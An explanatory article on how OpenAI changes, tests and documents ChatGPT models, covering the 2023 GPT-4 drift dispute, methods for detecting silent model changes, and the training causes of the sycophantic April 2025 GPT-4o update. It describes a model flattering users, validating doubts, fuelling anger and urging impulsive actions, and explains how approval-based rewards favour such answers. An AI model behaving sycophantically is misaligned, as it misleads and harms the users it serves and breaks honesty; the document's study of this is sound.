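# Undocumented ChatGPT model updates and the April 2025 sycophancy rollback

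## How OpenAI updates, tests and documents the models in ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public in November 2022. It runs on large language models, which are programs that write text. Their behaviour depends on billions of numerical values, called weights, that are set during training. Each model has a name users know, such as GPT-4o or GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI regularly changes the model behind an existing name, and its notices of those changes have ranged from several paragraphs to a single sentence. In April 2025, one such change made GPT-4o so flattering and agreeable that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The second of the company's two postmortems, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also describes how OpenAI trained and tested updates at the time.

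Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, already had a rule against it, in a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". The section says that the facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question, and that on matters of taste the model should be "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

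In one example in that section, a user asks for an opinion of a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room. The poem doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. OpenAI accepts a reply that praises the specific detail, suggests a stronger image and mentions the missing pattern. It rejects a reply that gives much the same praise but doesn't mention the pattern. The rejected reply contains nothing false, so a check on facts alone would pass it, which suggests why sycophancy is hard to test for.

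Sycophancy covers more than compliments. OpenAI first described the April model as "overly flattering or agreeable", in a statement the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog. In its second postmortem, the company added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### One name, several versions

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model's weights. Software developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (the API) can often choose a snapshot and stay on it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *chat-latest*, snapshots "let you lock in a specific version of the model". However, the label chat-latest points to whichever Instant model, the quick-answering kind, ChatGPT currently uses, and the page lists no dated snapshots of it. Developers who use chat-latest to get the same model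 as ChatGPT users therefore have to accept each update.

OpenAI has worked this way since at least August 2024, when it introduced a similar label, chatgpt-4o-latest. Digital Trends quoted the company's description of it as a "dynamic model continuously updated to the current version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT". The API also had a separate "gpt-4o" label, so two people who both said they were using GPT-4o could be using different models. According to an explanation in a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, "gpt-4o" still led to a snapshot from August 2024, while chatgpt-4o-latest had changed the week of the post.

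In August 2026, OpenAI likewise released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna but kept the older versions in Codex, its coding tool, and in Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer professional tasks. Because the names had not changed, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* distinguishes the versions by month, as the "July" and "August" releases.

OpenAI changes models that people already use in four ways, all of which appear in its *Model Release Notes*, a dated list on the company's help site. One way is to release new weights, as it did in the GPT-4o update of 27 March 2025. OpenAI reported that the updated model wrote cleaner code, followed detailed instructions more closely and used fewer emojis. It also made the same version available to developers as the newest snapshot of chatgpt-4o-latest.

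A second way is to edit the system prompt, the instructions that the company places before every conversation. This needs no retraining. On 12 May 2025 OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt so that the model would call the image generator when a user wanted a picture. On 22 January 2026 it edited GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model's default personality more conversational. Because the first edit repaired one tool and the second changed the tone of ordinary conversation, it is hard to predict from the method alone how much users will notice.

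OpenAI can also change which model answers a message. ChatGPT has used a router to make that choice since GPT-5 launched in August 2025. For a time, OpenAI used the router to send conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models, but on 3 October 2025 it began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead. OpenAI released a newly trained GPT-5 Instant at the same time and announced both changes in one notice.

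The last of the four is thinking time, the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. OpenAI can reduce it without changing the model's name or weights. In January 2026 it did so for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking, saying that users preferred faster responses.

It is often hard for outsiders to tell which of these has happened. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI announced a "more measured and grounded" tone for GPT-5.2 Instant but did not say what it had changed. The same day, it recorded in its developer *Changelog* that the matching API label now pointed to the latest model in ChatGPT, which suggests new weights. A week earlier, it had told developers explicitly that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40 per cent faster in the API and that the "model weights are unchanged".

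### From training to a release candidate

OpenAI calls its routine improvements "mainline updates". In May 2025 it said it had released five major ones to GPT-4o in the year since that model's launch, focusing on personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text and shapes how it behaves in conversation.

OpenAI described post-training as having two stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt. OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals, then adjusts the model's weights to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model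 Spec, and whether users like it.

The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. OpenAI gave no formula, but a simple weighted average with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose one signal scores accuracy and another scores how much users like an answer, both from 0 to 1. A frank answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for liking, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up 80 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores 0.80 and the flattering one 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the frank answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training now favours the flattering answer even though neither signal has changed.

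An update usually involves many small adjustments to the training process. OpenAI's teams test each one independently, then combine them into a single candidate for launch. Adjustments that do well alone may interact badly, as OpenAI suspected had happened in April 2025, so it is very important how the company examines the combined model.

### The review before release, as of May 2025

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI used the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. These tests are easy to repeat on every candidate model, but they measure only what their designers thought to include.

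Spot checks were meant to make up for that. Experienced staff who knew the Model Spec well spent "significant time", in OpenAI's words, talking to each new model to judge whether its replies felt helpful and respectful. OpenAI informally called these "vibe checks" and acknowledged that they involved an element of judgement and taste. Because spot checks produce opinions, their results are hard to weigh against test scores.

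OpenAI used safety evaluations to check whether the model met the company's minimum standard. Most of them covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health, and was extending its tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception.

OpenAI ran two further checks on only some releases. It examined whether models that might be at the frontier of capability could help cause severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons attacks. People inside and outside the company also red teamed frontier models and products that opened up new risks, which means they deliberately attacked them to find weaknesses. A routine update to an existing chat model would not necessarily qualify for either check.

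OpenAI then ran A/B tests on promising candidates that had been through the safety checks, giving the new version to a small number of users. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. These figures measure what people liked and kept using, so they also rise when people enjoy bad advice.

Failure did not have the same consequence at every step. The table gives the position as OpenAI described it in May 2025.

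| Check | Effect on a launch |
|---|---|
| Safety tests against malicious use | Could block it |
| Frontier-risk checks and red teaming, where they applied | Carried weight in the final decision; OpenAI counted such safety risks as launch-blocking |
| Questions about suicide, health and other high-stakes matters | Part of the safety evaluations; OpenAI did not specify whether failure blocked a launch |
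| Hallucination and deception tests | Mostly tracked progress over time |
| Offline evaluations of capability and personality | Informed the decision; OpenAI gave no pass mark |
| Spot checks | Informed the decision |
| A/B tests | Informed the decision |
| Sycophancy | No dedicated test before deployment |

OpenAI set firm limits for dangers from users with bad intentions, but relied on judgement for dangers from the model's own manner towards ordinary users. The people making that judgement could let good scores outweigh a tester's unease. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but the release process included no measurement to enforce this. After April 2025, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a launch.

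### Where OpenAI publishes changes

The Model Release Notes are the closest thing to a history of the models in ChatGPT. They cover launches, updates, retirements and revisions of the Model Spec, but the level of detail varies widely. The entire entry for GPT-4o mini on 5 November 2024 is one sentence listing the kinds of user who would get the update. The 16 March 2026 entry for GPT-5.3 Instant is barely longer but far more useful, because it describes a change that users could quickly check. OpenAI said the model would use fewer teasing phrases, such as "You'll never believe…".

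A separate page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, mainly covers changes to the product, which in the autumn of 2026 included flashcards, account switching and a new way to pay in Vietnam. It also lists some model changes, including the arrival of GPT-6 in ordinary chats on 7 October 2026, but not all of them. OpenAI published a safety document on an update to GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October 2026. On 31 October, the release notes had an entry for 29 October about usage allowances but none about the Luna update, although Luna was the model that people on the Free and Go plans used.

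OpenAI's API *Changelog* for developers covers prices, new features and labels well, but behaviour poorly. The entries for chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026 have nearly the same wording. In each, OpenAI reports that the label points to a newer model, recommends another model for serious use and adds that it will update the snapshot regularly. It doesn't mention how the replies differ. The changelog also has no entry for the GPT-4o update of 27 March 2025, even though OpenAI released that version to developers the same day. By November 2026 OpenAI also ran a combined feed for ChatGPT and the API, titled *Note de lansare* in its Romanian edition.

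OpenAI publishes test results mostly in system cards, its reports on the safety of its models. It describes the *GPT-5.6 System Card* as a detailed account of its work to understand and reduce that model family's risks before deployment. A typical card gives scores on requests for forbidden content and may also classify the model under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. In May 2025 OpenAI said it described its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". Smaller updates, including those that changed a model's personality, therefore had no regular place for published results.

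An addendum is a shorter report on a later version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, for example, compares the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant on the same evaluations, which readers need to judge the update. OpenAI also revises cards after publication. According to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the company corrected scores on a health benchmark on 22 September 2026 because it had misconfigured the earlier test, and added an appendix on two newer models the same day. OpenAI now publishes cards and addenda together on one site, *Deployment safety*.

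Each of these scores applies to a particular snapshot of a model. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* that the comparison figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. Scores also depend on how much reasoning the model does. OpenAI ran its safety evaluations of the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings in use, explaining that these covered the vast majority of use. If the snapshot or thinking time later changes, a published score may no longer describe the model that users get.

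On 14 May 2025, OpenAI launched the Safety Evaluations Hub, another channel for publishing safety results. System cards give results at launch, but OpenAI said the hub would share them "on an ongoing basis", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The company promised periodic updates but did not promise one for every change. It described the hub's contents as "a subset" of its safety results, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*.

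OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". The Spec sets out how models should behave and does not report how any one snapshot actually behaves. In the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed to further transparency when it adapts behaviour "in significant ways", and gave system messages as an example, but it did not define "significant".

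### Three questions to ask of an update

Notices are spread over many pages, but readers can ask the same three questions about every update, whether it changed weights, instructions, routing or thinking time.

1. Did OpenAI announce the update at or before release? A short entry on any of its public pages is enough, provided that people could read it by the time the new version reached them. An explanation some weeks later has its uses, but it does not help someone who is wondering today why the answers have changed.

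2. Did OpenAI explain in the notice how the model's behaviour would change? "Improved quality" does not meet this test. Fewer teasing phrases, with examples, does.

3. Did OpenAI publish test results for the new version? Results for an earlier snapshot under the same name do not count, and neither does a general assurance that the model passed the company's checks.

The November 2024 entry for GPT-4o mini meets only the first of these standards. The March 2026 entry for GPT-5.3 Instant meets the first two but includes no test results.

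## Unexplained changes to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 2023 to March 2025

By mid-2023, many regular ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, was getting worse. OpenAI denied having degraded it. In July, three researchers at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, published a study that seemed to prove the users right. Confino (2023) reported in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…* that accuracy on one kind of question had dropped from 98 per cent to 2 per cent.

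### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. They sent each pair of snapshots the same questions through the API, using the default system prompt and a low temperature of 0.1 (temperature controls how much a model's answers vary at random). For each task they recorded a main score, the average length of the answers and how often the two snapshots gave different answers. These are the main scores for GPT-4 in the paper's current version, which covers more tasks than the version that made the news.

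| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers in a range: correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Opinion-survey questions: answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Short programs: ran exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Multi-step questions, using search software: exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
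| US medical licensing exam: correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

(A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, again and again, eventually gives 1.)

GPT-4 improved on some tasks, greatly on the multi-step questions and slightly on an eighth task, visual puzzles. Answering fewer sensitive questions was arguably an improvement too, because the researchers had picked questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly. GPT-3.5's accuracy at recognising primes rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

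Chance cannot explain all of these differences. When the researchers gave the opinion survey to the same GPT-3.5 snapshot twice, 2.8 per cent of its answers differed for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. When they compared the March version with the June version, 27 per cent of the answers differed.

The best-known criticism came from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), whose *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive initial training, which companies don't repeat for an update. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and mostly affects which capabilities the model displays for a given prompt. A worse score on one prompt may therefore mean only that the model now needs a different prompt.

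Narayanan and Kapoor applied this to the two tasks on which the paper's first version had reported a decline in GPT-4's performance. In the code test, the June model had put formatting marks around its programs, and the researchers had counted these answers as failures without checking whether the code was correct. In the maths test, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100 per cent and one that always answered "composite" would score zero. Narayanan and Kapoor tested both versions on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". They concluded that both were guessing and were equally bad at the task.

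Chen and his co-authors later revised both tests. With the extra text stripped from the programs, GPT-4 scored 52 per cent in March and 70 per cent in June. The critics were therefore right about code, since the model had got better at programming but worse at following the instruction to output only code. The result on primes is less clear. The researchers added 500 composite numbers, and the June version still called almost everything composite, so it scored about as well as random guessing. But the March version scored 84 per cent, far too high for a model that always gives the same answer.

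The two teams' choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, with no factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts. Chen and colleagues sampled at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version could immediately recognize that an even number wasn't prime, so it had some skill with ordinary numbers that it may have lacked with hard ones.

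The teams also interpreted the same answer differently. Asked whether 19,997 was prime, the March model listed the primes it would need to test, stated that none divided the number and correctly concluded that it was prime. Chen and colleagues present this as correct reasoning, but Narayanan and Kapoor took it as evidence that the model had only pretended to test the primes, because it showed no divisions.

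The model's answers clearly became shorter. The researchers had asked it to think step by step, but its average answer on primes shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June, enough for a yes or no. Without the request to reason, the March version scored only 59.6 per cent, so its written steps accounted for about 24 of the 33 points by which it beat the June version. The June version scored about the same with or without the request. This fits the critics' view that OpenAI had altered the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that another prompt would have restored the March score.

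Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such changes do harm, because people spend a long time finding prompts that work and an update can make those prompts useless. In slides from October 2023, they summed up the finding as a need for "slightly different prompts". Even a slight difference can make software fail. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had to give a yes or no in square brackets. It complied 99.5 per cent of the time in March but 0.5 per cent in June, because the June version capitalised the first letter. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, a developer named Misra said that programmers come to trust a certain behaviour, it changes without their knowing, and "your whole application" starts to misbehave.

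The complaint about disclosure holds regardless of who was right about primes. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought it more likely that users were noticing old flaws as the novelty wore off, but he still said that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". If OpenAI had listed what it changed between March and June, the two research teams would have had much less to disagree about.

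### How outsiders can detect a change

The 2023 comparison was possible because OpenAI still offered both snapshots to developers. Once the older version is gone, a tester needs answers saved in advance. *ChatLog* (2023), an early attempt to build such a record, put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT monthly and daily and stored the replies.

Saved answers are only a start, because a model can answer the same question differently without having changed. A tester has to ask each question several times on both dates and compare the distributions of answers: which answers appear, and how often. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. They scored the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which the text matches, then calculated a gap between the two sets of answers:

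gap = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the model hasn't changed, answers from different dates should resemble each other about as much as answers from the same date, so the gap should be close to zero.

In an invented example, a tester asks a model ten times to name a colour in one word. It answers "blue" eight times and "green" twice. A month later, it answers "blue" three times and "green" seven times. Two answers score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In the first set, 58 of the 90 ordered pairs match, or 0.64. In the second, 48 of 90 match, or 0.53. Between the sets, 38 of 100 pairs match, or 0.38. The gap is 0.64 + 0.53 − 2 × 0.38, or about 0.42 when calculated from the unrounded values.

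To find out whether 0.42 is large, the tester repeatedly splits all twenty answers at random into two sets of ten. A gap at least that big turns up in about 7 per cent of the splits. Ten answers to one question provide very little evidence, so even a fall in "blue" from 80 to 30 per cent of the answers isn't enough to claim a change by the usual standard, which allows a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

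Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers to each. When they deliberately altered models by storing the weights less precisely or adding a hidden watermark to the output, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials. They also fine-tuned a model on computer code and could detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles, which shows that updates aimed at one skill can affect apparently unrelated answers.

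They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. Eleven of the services gave measurably different answers, and each check cost less than a dollar.

Researchers have since tried several approaches to the same problem. *You've Changed* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical method, to compare large samples of text. It suggests that developers share the cost through community-run observatories.

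Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made hourly checks far cheaper. They send the letter "x" and ask for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply. They read the log probabilities, which some services supply and which measure how likely the model was to pick each token. These vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages. They estimated that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, against $146 for Gao's test.

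The researchers tracked 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none on the 19 services run by OpenAI. They detected no change in OpenAI's dated GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 between June and December 2025. They set a high threshold for flagging changes, so they could have missed small ones, but the result supports OpenAI's assurance that a dated snapshot stays fixed. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also works only on services that provide log probabilities, and only 23 per cent of those the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter did so.

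*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Its method uses prompts for which two first words are almost exactly tied, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at the lowest temperature. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie. Suppose a tester sends five evenly split prompts three times each. If the model hasn't changed, the chance of getting the same first word all three times is one in four for a single prompt and about one in a thousand for all five. If each of the five prompts gives only one first word, the model has almost certainly changed.

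The team monitored 53 services in this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these matched a changelog entry in which the provider reported redirecting requests to an entirely different model.

Gao's test gives stronger evidence when it finds a difference between models than when it finds none. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an investigation of unofficial resellers, used the test to show that one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" differed from OpenAI's own. The paper cautioned that passing the test would not certify a service as genuine, since the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A test made up of encyclopaedia articles could easily miss an update that changed how a model talks to someone in distress.

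ChatGPT is harder to test for changes than a dated snapshot. Each new version replaces the old one, so testers must have saved suitable answers before the update, often without knowing that one was coming. The app has no temperature control and doesn't display log probabilities, which rules out the cheapest methods. Its answers also depend on the system prompt, on what it has stored about the user and on any A/B test that includes the account, so two accounts could get different answers on the same day without any general update. Testers could use chatgpt-4o-latest to query the model without the app, but they still had to collect answers before each update.

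Even a perfect test would show only that something had changed and roughly when. Users depended on OpenAI to explain an update's purpose and intended effects.

### The GPT-4o updates, August 2024 to March 2025

The first update in this series became public in early August 2024, when journalist Ryan Morrison reported that ChatGPT had received a "secret update" because its replies felt different and faster. He admitted that his evidence was anecdotal. A week later, OpenAI posted on X that a new GPT-4o model had been in ChatGPT "since last week", as Morrison recounted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI confirms that yes, ChatGPT really did get a secret upgrade* (2024). The company also said that this was not the dated GPT-4o snapshot it had just released to developers.

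On 12 August, OpenAI added a release note that began with the stock phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements". The company wrote that, according to experiments and feedback, users tended to prefer the new model. It added that it could not yet explain exactly how the answers differed, though it would have liked to.

Without an explanation, some users suspected a new method of multi-step reasoning, according to Digital Trends' *There's something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT* (2024), but an OpenAI spokesperson denied it. That Wednesday the company published a few specifications, including how much text the model could take in and produce, but gave no further account of how its answers had changed.

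On 3 September 2024, OpenAI released another update and announced it the same day in a two-sentence note. OpenAI wrote that the model was better at using uploaded files and at updating its memory with key parts of a conversation. Users could look for a difference in either, but would have to guess what "better" meant.

The note of 20 November was about the same length and applied to paying users. OpenAI described the model's writing as more natural and better suited to its audience, and promised deeper insights from uploaded files, but gave no examples. A change in writing style affects almost every conversation, and "more natural" could mean anything from shorter sentences to a chattier tone.

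OpenAI gave far more detail on 29 January 2025. It had moved the end date of GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024, which users could check by asking about events in between. It claimed that the model understood images better and did better in maths and science, and it named the benchmarks on which the model had improved but left out the scores. It also told users to expect more emojis, which was the first time in this series of updates that OpenAI had plainly described a change in the model's manner.

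The next update has no entry in OpenAI's Model Release Notes, which list nothing between a new reasoning model on 31 January 2025 and GPT-4.5 on 27 February. In mid-February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had "put out an update to ChatGPT (4o)", which he called "pretty good", BGR reported. A second BGR article, *Sam Altman says GPT-4.5 feels like AGI* (2025), described the update as "delivered quietly over the weekend".

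The update of 27 March 2025 was the best documented of the series. Besides cleaner code and closer attention to instructions, OpenAI listed what it called "fuzzy" improvements. Early testers had found the model better at understanding what users meant but hadn't said. The update also reduced emoji use, reversing a change OpenAI had announced two months earlier.

Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, complained that the only release notes he could find for the update were a single tweet, though the model had just taken second place on LM Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. He also called chatgpt-4o-latest risky to build software on.

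The table covers the three questions for all six updates. Where OpenAI gave no separate release date, the table lists the date of the note as the assumed release date.

| Update | Announced by the time of release? | Change in behaviour explained? | Test results published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | No, about a week late | No | No |
| 3 September 2024 | Yes | Partly | No |
| 20 November 2024 | Yes | Partly | No |
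| 29 January 2025 | Yes | Yes | No, benchmarks named without scores |
| Mid-February 2025 | Only in a post by Altman | No | No |
| 27 March 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |

OpenAI did not mention a safety report on the new version in any of the five notes, though it linked its notes to safety results on other occasions. When it launched the reasoning model o3-pro in June 2025, for instance, it referred readers to the system card for o3, which used the same underlying model. Without such a reference, users of the updated GPT-4o could not tell from the notes whether a change of tone had affected the model's answers to someone who was ill or suicidal.

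It is unclear which of these updates OpenAI regarded as major. In May 2025, it counted five major updates to personality and helpfulness. These may not be the updates described in the five dated notes up to March 2025, since the September note concerns files and memory. The February update, which had no note, and the update described in a further note on 25 April 2025 bring the number of candidates to seven. The five earlier notes don't show which updates OpenAI counted, because none of them mentions new post-training.

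### Was it too hard to describe the changes?

In the August note, OpenAI said it gave so few specifics because working out how to measure behaviour improvements in detail and explain them was "an ongoing area of research in itself".

Much of this is true. In the dispute over GPT-4, a test that used only prime numbers made a change in the model's default answer look like a collapse in mathematical ability. Narayanan and Kapoor listed sensitivity to the exact prompt among the hard problems in evaluating language models, and a company testing its own model faces it too. Gao and colleagues' experiment with code and Wikipedia articles suggests that an update can have effects well beyond its target. No company could list every way an update might change hundreds of millions of conversations.

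But users needed much less than a complete list. OpenAI could have given the date of the August release and added an entry for the February update without any research. The company said that experiments had shown a preference for the August model, but it didn't publish how large the preference was or what kinds of question it had tested. Chen and his colleagues had already shown in 2023 that simple statistics are informative. A short note could have included the average length of answers, the share of questions the model declines and the share of answers that differ from the previous version's.

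OpenAI's later notes weaken the excuse further. In January 2025 it warned users about emojis, and in March it passed on early testers' impressions, which it labelled "fuzzy". It could do both without a new science of measuring behaviour. The difficulty of the research explains why OpenAI couldn't describe an update fully, but not why it described some updates so briefly, described one a week late and left another out of its release notes.

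## How training made the April 2025 GPT-4o update sycophantic

OpenAI published two explanations within a week of releasing the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It discussed the training itself in the second, published on 2 May.

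The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (details ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believed that together they had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI acknowledged that they can also favour agreeable answers.

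OpenAI was surer of some parts of this account than of others.

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI put it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings | Stated as fact |
| Each change looked beneficial when tested alone | Stated as fact, without results |
| The changes combined to make the model sycophantic | An "early assessment"; each "may have played a part" |
| The changes weakened the primary reward signal | "We believe" |
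| User ratings amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | In some cases; no evidence of a broad effect |

The rollback is good evidence that something in the update made the model sycophantic, since OpenAI found the earlier version more balanced, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. The claim that each change looked beneficial doesn't show this either. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so "beneficial" meant that a change had done well on other measures. The signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could alone have made the model sycophantic without the tests detecting it.

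It's also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In its first post, OpenAI listed thumbs ratings among the signals it uses to teach its models, as if this were normal practice. In the second, it called the reward signal based on them "additional". Willison was surprised that OpenAI had collected the ratings for a couple of years but apparently not used them this way before. Both posts could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings for something else, such as choosing training examples, but it didn't explain the difference.

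### How a new signal can outweigh an old one

As the earlier example with accuracy and liking showed, a change in weights alone can make training favour flattery. Writing the total reward as a weighted sum shows exactly where the switch happens:

total reward = (1 − w) × primary signal + w × user approval

Here w is the share of the weight that goes to approval. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's real formula may be more complicated.

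| Weight on approval (w) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| One third | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The frank answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3w. The totals are equal when w is one third, and the flattering answer's is higher when w is above that.

The tipping point depends on how strongly each signal separates the two answers. In this example, the primary signal favours frankness by 0.2 and approval favours flattery by 0.4, so the tipping point is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4). If the primary signal favoured frankness by only 0.05, flattery would win once approval had more than 11 per cent of the weight. The gap could easily be that small for questions of taste, because a signal that mainly checks facts would hardly distinguish a frank opinion of someone's poem from a flattering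 one.

By the same arithmetic, two changes could be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1 and each change adds an approval signal with a weight of 0.3. With either change alone, approval makes up 23 per cent of the total and the frank answer scores higher. With both, approval makes up 37.5 per cent and the flattering answer scores higher, even though the primary signal's weight is still 1. However, the only reward signal OpenAI described adding was the one based on ratings, and it didn't explain how changes to memory or data could have weakened the primary signal.

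Even a slightly higher reward for flattery can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward usually comes from a "reward model" trained to predict which answers people prefer. In the idealised version it studies, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A higher β means that training favours high-reward answers more strongly.

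At 40 per cent approval in the table, the flattering answer leads by only 0.04. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, it gives the flattering one 60 per cent of the time with β at 10 and 88 per cent of the time with β at 50.

Shapira and his co-authors proved that training that changes a model only slightly makes it agree more with a user's false belief if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The size of the increase also depends on the starting model, and is small if that model almost never agrees with the particular falsehood.

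To see how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then generated several ordinary answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the rest. Training with such reward models can therefore make a model more sycophantic in a large minority of conversations while making it more honest in most.

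### How much people prefer agreement

The weighted sum produces flattery only if people give flattering answers better ratings. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, a team mostly from the rival AI company Anthropic, had found signs of this eighteen months before the April update. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), they studied 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data, in which a person had chosen the more helpful answer from each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then used the features to predict the person's choice.

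The predictions were right 71.3 per cent of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the choice, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. They scored replies with the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. A sycophantic reply scored higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained corrections,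 though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts and the workers could not look anything up.

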